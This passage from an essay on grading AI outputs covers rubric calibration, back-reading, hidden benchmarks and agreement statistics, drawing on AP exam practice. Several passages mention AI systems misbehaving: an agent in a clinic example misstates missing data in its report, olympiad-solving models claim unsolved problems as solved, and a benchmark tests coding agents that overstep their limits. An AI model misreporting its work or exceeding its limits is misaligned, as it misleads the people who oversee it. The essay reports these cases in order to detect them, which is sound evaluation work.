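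So people who had no part in writing the rubric applied it about as consistently as the people who wrote it. Their average scores also agreed closely with the rubric writers' scores, at 0.82 or higher on every scale. But two raters are a very small sample, and the task suits ordinary readers. Most people can tell whether a reply contains any usable advice, but far fewer could tell whether the agent in the clinic example chose a suitable test, or would see why it matters that all 40 blanks come from after the change.

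### Mistakes that students rarely make

Neither teaching nor AP training prepares a grader for the errors models typically make. One of Ariel and Laban's training examples is a reply to someone with newly diagnosed diabetes and no insurance, who asks how to afford insulin. The reply is full of reassurance and mentions that "there are programs out there" without naming one. According to a note for raters, this looks like partial help but deserves only a 1 out of 3 for advancing the user's goal, because the person can't act on it.

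An AP Reader might well be more generous. Readers learn to reward what a student has done and to keep looking for points. One Psychology Reader had to read a student's complete lyrics to "Ice Ice Baby" in case they earned a point. Ariel and Laban's rule is nearly the opposite. A rater who can't decide between two neighboring scores has to choose the lower one. That seems right for grading models, which can easily produce sentences that sound like part of a good answer.

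The habit of reading everything is more useful. Kelly explains that a Reader has to finish even an essay that seems off topic, because a later page might earn a point. A transcript grader with this habit would read every tool result, and might find a reason to take a point away. In the clinic example, the agent's false statement about missing data looks fine until the grader compares it with the count of blanks. An AP Statistics Reader grades a handwritten answer, normally without a separate record of how the student worked it out, so even a very experienced Reader would need practice at checking a report against such a record.

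### Exam graders who graded models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example of exam grading on model answers. OpenAI gave GPT-4 free-response questions from the 2022 AP exams. It sent the essays, in subjects such as English and history, to one or two contractors experienced in grading such essays. It graded the more technical answers itself, using the College Board's published rubrics. GPT-4 got a 5 in AP Statistics, the highest grade.

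That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the method has a weakness that later studies share, because a published rubric doesn't come with the day of training that Readers get. Cody had read the College Board's scoring notes as a teacher but found them too vague to show how the grading worked, which is partly why she became a Reader.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students, provides a closer example of exam graders scoring a model. Its coordinators are mathematicians who settle each contestant's scores with the leaders of that contestant's team. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that coordinators had graded its Gemini Deep Think model by the same criteria as the students. The model solved five of the six problems and received 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for its own model, but three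 former IMO medalists graded that model and had to agree unanimously.

Both groups were well qualified to judge a proof. The coordinators' score is more convincing as an exam result because they already knew how the contest treats partial solutions to those problems, and because the company being tested didn't choose them as graders. Proofs also suit exam graders unusually well because the whole argument is on the page. A grader can find any gap by reading carefully and has no tool log to check.

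Even with proofs, models can fail differently from students. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people with olympiad experience grade several models' solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. They noted that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models consistently claimed to have solved problems they had not. A grader used to students might take a confident conclusion as weak evidence that the preceding steps are sound, but it was no evidence with those models.

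### Training in two AI studies

Most studies of model outputs don't use exam graders, and they train their graders for much less time than the AP program does. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated grader could replace people who rate recorded calls with a customer-support voice agent. To get human scores for comparison, their employer, Salesforce, contracted three raters who had never used the product.

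Each rater first scored the same five sessions alone, on eight qualities such as speech clarity and natural rhythm. Each quality had a scale from 1 to 5, with descriptions of a 1, a 3 and a 5. The raters then met with a moderator, went through their disagreements one quality at a time and agreed on how to read the rubric. Nobody changed the descriptions, and the notes on what the raters had agreed were informal. After the meeting, the raters scored all 209 sessions in the study.

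The raters still applied different standards after the meeting. On speech clarity, one rater's average was 3.74 and another's was 4.85, although they had scored the same recordings. The gap on audio clarity was just as large, 3.66 against 4.78. For the sound quality of interruptions, all three scores were within one point of each other in only 17.7 percent of sessions. Sayyad and colleagues also report chance-corrected agreement close to zero on all eight qualities. This is partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, but that doesn't explain the differences between the raters' averages. One rater was more severe than another by about a point out of five, and AP coaching is meant to remove this kind of difference.

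Setting correct scores for the five sessions, or having the raters score new sessions after the meeting to check whether the discussion had helped, could have revealed this before the main batch. Instead, the raters compared their scores only with one another's and went straight from the meeting to the real work. The researchers estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute session, so scoring another five would have taken each rater about half an hour, compared with 21 to 28 hours for all 209.

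Ariel and Laban's procedure was more careful. They started with ten shared responses, then scored separately in batches of up to 20. Both scored every response, which is more double scoring than the AP Reading normally does, and they discussed any disagreement of two points or more. Their guide has nine worked examples with reasons for each score, including cases that had caused trouble during calibration. These examples serve much the same purpose as annotated AP benchmarks.

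The procedure also sets a target for agreement of at least 0.7 on all three scales. The authors met it, with 0.91, 0.91 and 0.76, but they note that two people who develop a rubric together are almost bound to agree closely. Because the target applies to the complete set of scores, it can show only at the end that the grading went badly, whereas an AP pass mark can stop an inaccurate grader at the beginning. Neither study reports a calibration score that raters had to reach before starting.

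### How large a calibration set needs to be

A pass mark works only if the calibration set is large enough. Suppose that one grader gives the correct score 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent, and that both need to match at least 80 percent of the answers in the set. If their errors on different answers are independent, their chances of passing are as follows:

| Answers in the set | Matches needed | Chance that the 90% grader passes | Chance that the 70% grader passes |
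|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 53% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |

The weaker grader is more likely to pass than fail when the test has only five answers to grade. Sayyad and colleagues' raters each gave 40 scores during calibration, but only five for any one quality, so even requiring a pass mark would have been a poor way to check whether a rater scored speech clarity too severely.

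Extra attempts weaken the test further. If the 70 percent grader gets three tries at different sets of 20 and doesn't improve between them, the chance of passing at least once rises from 24 to 56 percent. An AP Reader who fails gets coaching before trying again, and the second attempt is useful only if the coaching works.

An AI study could copy this on a small scale. Whoever has final say over the rubric would score about 20 transcripts in advance and write down the reasons. The set should cover the range of quality and include errors typical of models, such as a report that misstates one of its own checks. Graders would practice on other transcripts, discuss them, and then score the 20 alone. The study should count matches and also compare each grader's average with the correct average, because a grader who is always one point too low needs different coaching from one whose errors go both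 ways.

It would also make sense to include a few transcripts that every grader must score correctly. In a set like the clinic example, a grader could match 19 of the 20 scores and still miss the most serious error by believing the false statement about missing data. That grader should have more training before grading transcripts whose scores will be used.

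## Checking the grades while grading goes on

A grader who passes a calibration set can apply the rubric but may not keep applying it correctly over a thousand answers. Readers get tired, misread handwriting and come across answers unlike any in their training, so the AP program keeps checking their scores all week.

### Checks during the AP Reading

Table leaders answer Readers' questions and do much of the checking by back-reading, which means rereading answers that Readers have already scored. When a table leader disagrees with a score, the leader and the Reader discuss the answer until they agree on a score, according to Starnes in Chance. The question team consults regularly with the table leaders and occasionally sends Readers "board notes" that refine the rubric, although these come too late for answers already graded. In rare cases, the team retrains a Reader who still has trouble.

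The available figures on how much table leaders back-read come from essay subjects, not Statistics. In English Plus' *Reflections on the 2021 English Literature AP Reading* (2021), a table leader with eleven Readers says the goal is 10 percent of the table's essays. A Reader who kept a diary for Inside Higher Ed, when Readers still graded on paper, had a table leader who back-read more than 10 percent in the first days. The table leader changed 25 percent of the scores "a little or a lot", presumably a quarter of those he had checked. The scale went up to 9, so many of the changes may have been small.

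Regrading ten percent of the answers is a lot of work for one person. If eight Readers each grade 1,100 answers, their table leader has to regrade 880, which is 80% of one Reader's load.

The table leader in the diary also received statistics on speed and scores, and told his Readers that their average was slightly above the room's 4.88. This comparison takes no extra reading. If Readers get answers at random, a table whose average is well above the room's is probably too lenient. But a Reader who is too generous with some answers and too harsh with others can have a normal average.

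### How much back-reading repairs

Suppose a Reader grades 1,100 answers and gets 15 percent of them, or 165, wrong. If the table leader back-reads a random 10 percent of the answers and spots every mistake in that sample, they will find about 16 of the wrong scores and leave about 149 uncorrected.

Back-reading helps more by improving the Reader's later grading than by correcting earlier grades. If the table leader notices the problem after 200 answers and coaching halves the error rate, the Reader makes just under 100 mistakes in all. The coaching prevents almost 70 mistakes, while the regrading corrects about 10. If the coaching comes only after 600 answers, it prevents fewer than 40.

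Early checks are therefore useful, but they rely on small samples. Checking 10 percent of the first 200 answers means checking 20, and this Reader will have made three mistakes in them on average. A table leader who steps in at three or more mistakes has about a 60 percent chance of catching the problem, and about an 8 percent chance of stepping in with a Reader whose error rate is only 5 percent.

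The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government survey of what students know. According to *Backreading* (2008), from NCES, the statistics center that runs NAEP, supervisors aim to back-read at least 5 percent of each day's work, starting with the scorers who struggled in training. If several scorers need the same correction, the supervisor stops the scoring and goes through examples with the whole group. Starting with weak scorers finds more mistakes per answer regraded, but it exaggerates how common mistakes are, so an evaluator who wants to report an error rate also needs a random sample.

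A supervisor who back-reads is also judging a score that someone has already given, and accepting a plausible score is easier than arriving at it independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of business school grading wrote their own rubrics and graded models' answers before they saw the automated grades. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones. When they later reviewed the automated scores, they rated 96 percent as acceptable or mainly acceptable. These figures measure different things, but with only the review, researchers would have had a much better impression of the automated grader.

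Back-reading also can't correct a table leader who misreads the rubric. In Undark's *Advanced Placement Exams Grading System Gets Low Marks* (2021), some AP Readers privately described two table leaders who disagreed about a valid answer that the rubric didn't cover. Readers had to follow their own leader, so the same answer could be marked right at one table and wrong at the other. Question leaders evaluate the table leaders, according to The Glen Echo, and a board note can settle such a case for everyone, but only after someone notices that the tables differ.

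### Second readings

Evaluators can find such differences by having two graders from different tables score the same answer independently. NAEP did this for 25 percent of the written answers in its 2000 reading assessment, according to NCES's *Reading Interrater Reliability* (2008). Supervisors saw the results in a grid, with one scorer's scores in the rows and the other scorers' in the columns, so that matching scores fell on the diagonal. If most of a scorer's disagreements are on the same side of the diagonal, that scorer is probably too severe or too lenient. Under a later rule described by NCES, 5 percent of answers are scored twice in large samples and 25 percent in small ones.

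A second reading changes a score only if someone settles the disagreement. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo, who works for the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, argues against settling disagreements when only some answers get a second reading. Palermo imagines two students, Casey and Leila, with answers of similar quality. Casey's answer gets two readings, a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's gets one reading, a 0, and keeps that score. The same objection applies to back-reading, since table leaders reread only some students' answers.

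This kind of unfairness matters less when evaluators report averages. No model gains an advantage as long as evaluators choose the transcripts to regrade at random from every model. They can also use the regraded sample to adjust the overall average. If regrading lowers the sample's average from 2.3 to 2.1, the average for all the transcripts is probably about 0.2 too high.

Exam boards could avoid the unfairness by having two people grade everything, at roughly twice the cost. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, found strong support for double marking in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s. In a 1964 experiment, the average correlation between four biology teachers' marks was 0.64, rising to 0.84 when the marks were averaged in pairs. Newer studies found much smaller gains. In a 2005 study, random pairing significantly improved agreement with the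 senior examiner for at most a quarter of the examiners, and made it worse for one. An analysis of 512,224 marks from live exams also found only small improvements. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported that using two examiners on a 16-mark business studies question lowered the chance of a correct grade by about 2 percentage points.

Averaging in a second grader's scores can make exactly right scores less common. Suppose that each grader is wrong on 15 percent of answers, always by one point, and equally often too high and too low. With one grader, 85 percent of the scores are exactly right. If a second grader makes independent mistakes and the final score is the average of the two, only about 73 percent are exactly right, because either grader's mistake can spoil a score that the other had right. Most of the errors are then half a point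 instead of a whole point, so the average distance from the right score still falls, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 points.

### Hidden benchmarks

Evaluators can also mix pre-scored responses in with the unscored ones, without telling graders which are which. According to Best of SNO, the AP program has done this since 2020 and shows Readers a running measure of their accuracy, which one Reader found "kind of intense".

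English exam boards call these responses seeds. Holmes, Morin and colleagues explain in *Marking consistency studies* that the principal examiner scores them in advance, sometimes with a few senior colleagues. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), examiners who stay close enough to the official score carry on, and the others may get guidance or have to retrain or stop. Having graders at every table score the same seeds will also reveal a table leader's private rule, if a seed tests it.

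Boards allow a margin because some answers deserve more than one score. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) gives the example of an essay on the border between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge, where neither a 7 nor an 8 would be an error. A margin of one point is too generous on a scale from 0 to 4, since a 2, a 3 or a 4 would all pass for an answer that deserves a 3. For AP-style scores, it makes more sense to choose benchmarks with only one defensible score and count exact matches.

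Hidden benchmarks show whose work needs regrading, but they don't correct the scores themselves. At the Welsh exam board WJEC, officials who review an examiner's marking can let the marks stand, adjust them or have a senior examiner mark the work again. Regrading everything the Reader in the example graded could correct all 165 mistakes, but it would take another grader about a week.

The costs below are for the same 1,100 answers:

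| Check | What it detects | Extra gradings | Scores it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-reading 10 percent | Differences from the table leader | 110, by a senior grader | Wrong scores in the sample |
| Second reading of 25 percent | Differences between graders | 275 | None, unless someone settles the disagreements |
| Full double grading | Differences between graders on every answer | 1,100 | Potentially any score on which the graders differ |
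| One hidden benchmark per 25 answers | Differences from the senior graders' consensus | 44, plus the work of choosing and scoring the benchmarks | None directly |

Hidden benchmarks take the least work of these checks once they have been prepared. They work well alongside a small amount of random back-reading, which can catch mistakes on kinds of answers that the benchmarks don't include.

### Settling a disagreement

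Suppose one grader misses the blanks and gives the clinic transcript a 4, while another notices them and gives it a 2. A senior grader who checks the tool results will choose the 2. This holds everyone to one standard, but the result depends on how good the senior grader's judgment is.

Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which the clinic rubric doesn't allow for this report. Averaging works better when both scores are defensible, as with the essay that fell between a 7 and an 8.

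Researchers usually bring in a third grader only when the first two disagree. If both graders overlook the blanks and give a 4, nobody rechecks the score. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, studied this procedure in a test of spoken English and concluded that it can miss other suspicious ratings. Some researchers also use it for automated grading. In *NoeVera* (2026), two language models score each response, and a third grader settles any difference above a fixed threshold.

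The two graders can also talk until they agree. *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* reports that this is popular where money is short because it needs no third person. It should work well for the clinic transcript, because the second grader can point to the blank rows. It is less reliable when the rubric is unclear, since the more confident or senior person may get their way. In that case, whoever has authority over the rubric should decide and tell all the graders.

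Evaluators should choose the rule for resolving disagreements between graders before they see any scores. *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson et al., 2000) compared four common rules and found that the choice can change how reliable the scores appear and how many people pass.

### Why the original scores must be kept

If two graders match on 70 of 100 transcripts and discuss the other 30 until they agree, their final scores match on all 100. Only the 70 percent shows how often the graders reached the same score independently, and nobody can calculate it later if the final scores have replaced the originals.

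Bringing in a third grader to settle disagreements can be just as misleading. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) describes a university where pairs of faculty members scored 113 writing assignments from 0 to 4 on five qualities. When a pair differed by more than one point, a third person scored the assignment, and the university usually dropped the score furthest from the others. It then reported reliability between 0.56 and 0.75, on a measure that is near 1 when the scores contain little error. Reliability calculated from the original scores was between 0.09 and 0.47.

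For each quality, the university brought in a third person on only 11 to 16 percent of the assignments. But the graders disagreed most on these assignments, so replacing those scores removed most of the evidence of disagreement. Szafran applied the same procedure to random numbers and got an average reliability of 0.64, almost as high as the university's 0.67.

Some evaluators of AI agents do keep this evidence. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for how agents handle risk, had reviewers settle unresolved cases but recorded the final labels separately from each annotator's own. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had two experts label the behavior of phone-using agents without seeing each other's labels, and calculated their agreement before a third expert settled the differences.

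### Checks in AI evaluations

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes checks much like those at the AP Reading. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection, marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10 percent of proofs in the whole project got a second judge, compared with about 35 percent in a pilot of about 300 proofs. The researchers used the judges' feedback from the pilot to refine the instructions. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and talked to any judge who had many of them.

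The judges agreed on 90.4 percent of the proofs that two of them graded. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If every judge is wrong with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5 percent. At that rate, the roughly 4,550 proofs with only one judge would include about 230 wrong labels. The true number may be higher, because two judges can miss the same subtle gap in a proof.

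Most of the disagreements came from errors that a judge had overlooked, so clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them. The judges reported finding errors more easily with an automated summary of possible problems beside each proof. Such a summary could also lead two judges to the same mistake, although the researchers found no sign that it biased the verdicts.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports a second rating for 53 of 300 agent transcripts, and the two annotators agreed on 68 percent of the yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Sayyad and colleagues mixed 57 deliberately damaged recordings in with real calls to compare people with the automated grader, not to correct the raters as they worked.

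Checks like these take far longer per item than at the AP Reading, where readers grade an answer in about two minutes. Annotators for *Inter-Agent Influence* needed 10 to 40 minutes per transcript, so back-reading 30 of the 300 would take between 5 and 20 hours. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work, experts spent over an hour on each comparison.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers would describe their human graders and grading process and state how well the graders agreed. Developers should calculate that agreement from the original scores. It would also help readers to know how many scores a second person checked and how many of those changed.

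## Measuring agreement between graders

Several measures summarize how well two graders' scores for the same responses match. The same two graders can look mediocre on one measure and excellent on another.

### One table, four impressions

In this invented example, graders A and B each score the same 100 answers from 0 to 4. The rows give A's scores and the columns give B's.

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | Total |
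|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| A: 1 | 3 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| A: 2 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 19 |
| A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 25 | 29 | 19 | 10 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that got identical scores. Those answers are on the diagonal, and 14 + 18 + 22 + 14 + 8 = 76, so exact agreement is 0.76. Agreement within one point is 1.00, because A and B never differ by more than that. This standard is easy to meet on a scale with only five steps, where two graders who scored at random in these proportions would be within a point of each other about 60 percent of the time.

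Some exact matches are also luck. A grader who can't decide may guess and happen to match the other one. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, explains that such a match is no evidence that the graders have mastered the rating process. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, tries to remove the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed exact agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the graders scored independently but each kept their own overall proportion of each score. Each grader gives 17 percent of the answers a score of 0, so by chance both would give a 0 on 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9 percent, of the answers. Adding the corresponding products for all five scores gives pₑ = 0.222. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.222) / (1 − 0.222), or about 0.69.

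Kappa counts scores of 2 and 3 as the same disagreement as scores of 0 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. On a scale from 0 to 4, two scores that differ by d points get a credit of 1 − d²/16, so a one-point difference gets 0.94 and a four-point difference gets 0. With these credits, pₒ rises to 0.985 and pₑ to 0.815, and the same formula gives a weighted kappa of 0.92.

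The same table gives exact agreement of 0.76, agreement within one point of 1.00, kappa of 0.69 and quadratic weighted kappa of 0.92. About one answer in four would have received a different score from the other grader, but none would have changed by more than a point. Kappa is lower than exact agreement because it corrects for chance agreement and gives no credit for the 24 near misses. Quadratic weighted kappa also corrects for chance, but it gives almost full credit for each near miss.

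Quadratic weights are sometimes too lenient. If one grader gives the clinic transcript a 4 and another gives it a 2, quadratic weights still count this as three quarters of an agreement. Linear weights, which subtract a quarter for each point of difference, would count it as half. For the table above, linear weights give a kappa of 0.82.

Quadratic weighted kappa also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. When both graders have the same average and the same spread, it equals 1 minus the average squared difference between their scores divided by twice the variance of the scores. In the table this is 1 − 0.24/2.96, or about 0.92. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points instead of 1.2, the same 24 one-point disagreements would give only 0.67. An evaluator who compares several models of similar quality may therefore get a low kappa from graders who would have had a high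 one on student answers.

### Two more measures

Kappa belongs to a family of measures that share its formula and differ mainly in how they define pₑ (Klein, 2018, *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*). Two other measures in this family are common in AI evaluation.

Gwet's AC1 uses the formula

pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)

where q is the number of categories and πₖ is the share of all scores, from both graders together, that fall in category k. For the table this gives 0.195, so AC1 is 0.70, almost the same as kappa. The two measures separate when nearly all the scores fall in one category.

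Krippendorff's alpha also pools the graders' scores, but it defines chance agreement as Σ πₖ², the probability that two scores drawn from the pool are the same. It then corrects slightly for sample size by replacing pₒ with (1 − 1/N)pₒ + 1/N, where N is the total number of scores. With N = 200, alpha is 0.69, or 0.92 with quadratic weights. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of graders and with missing scores. When three graders give a response 2, 2 and 3, one of the three pairs agrees, so the response counts as one-third agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses alpha to measure how consistently an automated grader scores the same item across repeated runs.

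| Measure | Value in the example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.76 | Single scores have consequences |
| Agreement within one point | 1.00 | The evaluator wants to find serious disagreements on a scale with many steps |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | Two graders, and every mismatch is equally bad |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.92 | Two graders, ordered scores, and large gaps are much worse than small ones |
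| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | Unordered categories, one of them very common (though this use is disputed) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69, or 0.92 with quadratic weights | Several graders who haven't all scored everything |

Researchers often describe such figures with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Agreement between the same two graders is thus "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by quadratic weighted kappa. Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out.

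The labels also don't account for sampling error. With only 100 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.69 runs from about 0.58 to 0.80. Klein describes a stricter rule from Gwet, under which researchers use the highest label they can claim with 95 percent confidence. The probability that the true kappa is above 0.61 is about 93 percent, so under Gwet's rule the agreement between these graders is only "moderate".

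### When failures are rare

Many AI evaluations record only whether a transcript passes or fails, and most transcripts pass. The choice of measure then makes an enormous difference. The two invented batches below each have 100 transcripts and eight disagreements:

| | Rare failures | Common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both graders fail | 2 | 46 |
| Only A fails | 4 | 4 |
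| Only B fails | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Share of A's failures that B also fails | 33% | 92% |

In the first batch, each grader passes 94 percent, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. In the second batch, chance agreement is 0.5 on both measures, so kappa and AC1 are equal.

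In his argument for AC1, Gwet assumes that graders are certain about some transcripts and score the rest at random, so they can agree by chance only where at least one of them is guessing. Kappa instead calculates chance agreement as if both graders were scoring every transcript at random. It therefore attributes 89 points of the graders' 92 percent agreement to chance, which seems odd when both of them read all 100 transcripts and found that most were fine.

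Nobody can observe how often graders guess. Gwet estimates it from how evenly the scores are split, and treats a lopsided split as a sign of little guessing. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the resulting term, 2π(1 − π), is also the probability that two independent graders with the same pass rate will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given raw agreement it rises as failures become rarer.

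Suppose that A and B each fail 6 percent of transcripts at random, without reading any. Their expected agreement is 0.887, so kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.87, which makes the 0.91 in the first batch much less impressive. Vach and Gerke give an even worse case, in which two graders each pass 90 percent of items and never fail the same one. The graders agree as little as those pass rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

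Kappa is also unstable when there are few failures. If one of the eight disagreements in the first batch had been a joint failure, kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29. If one of the two joint failures had been a disagreement, it would have been 0.13. A reliable estimate would require far more failures than this batch contains.

Recent AI studies deal with the problem in different ways. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. An automated grader's kappa with people fell slightly below zero on two rare kinds of violation, which the paper attributes largely to the rarity, since raw agreement was high. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK. For two categories,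 PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement, and it is 0.84 for both batches above. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha.

Reporting several measures is better than picking the most flattering one. But if the evaluation is meant to find failures, the low kappa is the better warning, because the graders disagreed on eight of the ten transcripts that either of them failed. AC1 mostly reflects the 90 easy passes. Publishing the four counts is most useful, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them and see how few failures there were.

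Evaluators can get a steadier estimate of kappa by double-scoring extra transcripts that are likely to be failures, but that estimate doesn't apply to the original mix of transcripts. Vach and Gerke warn against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa for the same scores.

### Severity and inconsistency

None of these measures shows whether one grader is harsher than the other. In the table of 0-to-4 scores, each grader gives the lower score on 12 answers, and both average 1.80. If B gave the lower score on all 24, exact agreement would still be 0.76, and kappa and quadratic weighted kappa would still round to 0.69 and 0.92, but A's average would be 1.92 and B's would be 1.68.

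The original disagreements come from inconsistency, which mostly averages out over many responses, but the new ones come from a difference in severity between the graders, which doesn't. If A graded all of one model's transcripts and B graded all of another's, two equally good models would end up about a quarter of a point apart.

With two graders who score everything, it is enough to compare their averages. When dozens of graders each score different responses, a low average may only mean that a grader got weak responses. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two explanations. It extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and in a common form it is

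log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a grader gives score k rather than the score just below it. Each term on the right is a number that a computer program estimates from all the scores together:

- θₙ is the quality of response n.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of item i, such as one part of the rubric.
- ρⱼ is the severity of grader j, and a higher value means a harsher grader.
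- τₖ is the threshold for score k, or how hard it is to move up to k from the score below.

Suppose θₙ − δᵢ − τ₃ is zero for a particular response and item. A grader with a severity of 0 is then equally likely to give a 3 or a 2. For a grader with a severity of 1, the odds of a 3 rather than a 2 fall to e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, so when this grader gives one of those two scores, it is a 3 about 27% of the time.

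The model allows for some random variation, but inconsistent grading shows up in the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores. A severe but consistent grader has an unusual ρⱼ and ordinary residuals, whereas an erratic grader may have average severity but many large residuals in both directions. If τₖ can differ between graders, its estimates can also show which graders avoid the ends of the scale.

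Winsteps, which makes a program for fitting many-facets Rasch models, describes each rater as an independent expert and not a "scoring machine" in its *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. AP training takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring Readers to set their own standards aside. The two approaches can still work together, because training rarely removes all differences between raters. *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition* (Engelhard and Myford, 2003) applied the model to the 1999 exam and found that Readers still differed in severity. Adjusting for this would have changed about 30 percent of students' final grades, almost always by one grade.

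Supervisors can also use the model to choose which scores to recheck. In 1992, 24 Readers made more than 50,000 judgments of AP Studio Art portfolios, too many to discuss one by one. Myford and Mislevy (1995), in *Monitoring and Improving a Portfolio Assessment System*, used the model to find unusual ratings, and separately discussed 18 portfolios on which two Readers had disagreed sharply. They needed these discussions because the statistics could identify unusual ratings but not explain them.

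### Linking the graders

The model can compare graders only if shared work connects them. Suppose one table of graders scores 200 transcripts and averages 2.4, and another scores 200 different ones and averages 1.9. The second table may be harsher, or its transcripts may be worse, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that comparisons within each table are still valid.

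The model can compare two graders who scored none of the same responses, as long as other graders link them. If A and B both score some responses, and B and C both score others, the model can compare A with C through B, though less precisely. In the strongest design, every grader scores every response. *Judging Plans and Facets* illustrates this design with a set of 1,152 ratings of AP essays, where any two readers can be compared directly.

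Most evaluations don't have the resources for that. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that when most work gets only one rating, all raters should also score one common set. Hidden benchmarks can serve as this set if every grader gets the same ones. Someone also needs to check that graders follow the plan, because those who are supposed to change partners may not. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings come in, while there is still time to connect separate groups.

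### Models for human and automated graders

Researchers have recently begun to apply the same ideas to AI evaluation. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fits a many-facet Rasch model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 people rated news summaries on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. On the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the adjustment for rater effects, two language models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people.

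Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient people rated them. This is possible, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, because they could not estimate a version that included source as a term. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, which may explain part of the new ranking. They call the study a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way to find unusual raters, such as one who was especially severe and avoided the ends of the scale.

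The UK AI Security Institute has developed a related method that includes human and automated graders in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give each response a position φ on a hidden continuous scale:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model)

β₀ is the overall average, β₁ is the grader's tendency to score high or low (negative for a severe grader), and β₂ is the effect of the model that wrote the response. Cutpoints c divide the hidden scale into scores, and the log-odds of a score of j or lower are cⱼ − φ. Like the Rasch model, this model separates a grader's severity from the quality of the work, but it compares all scores up to j with all scores above j, while the Rasch model compares neighboring scores.

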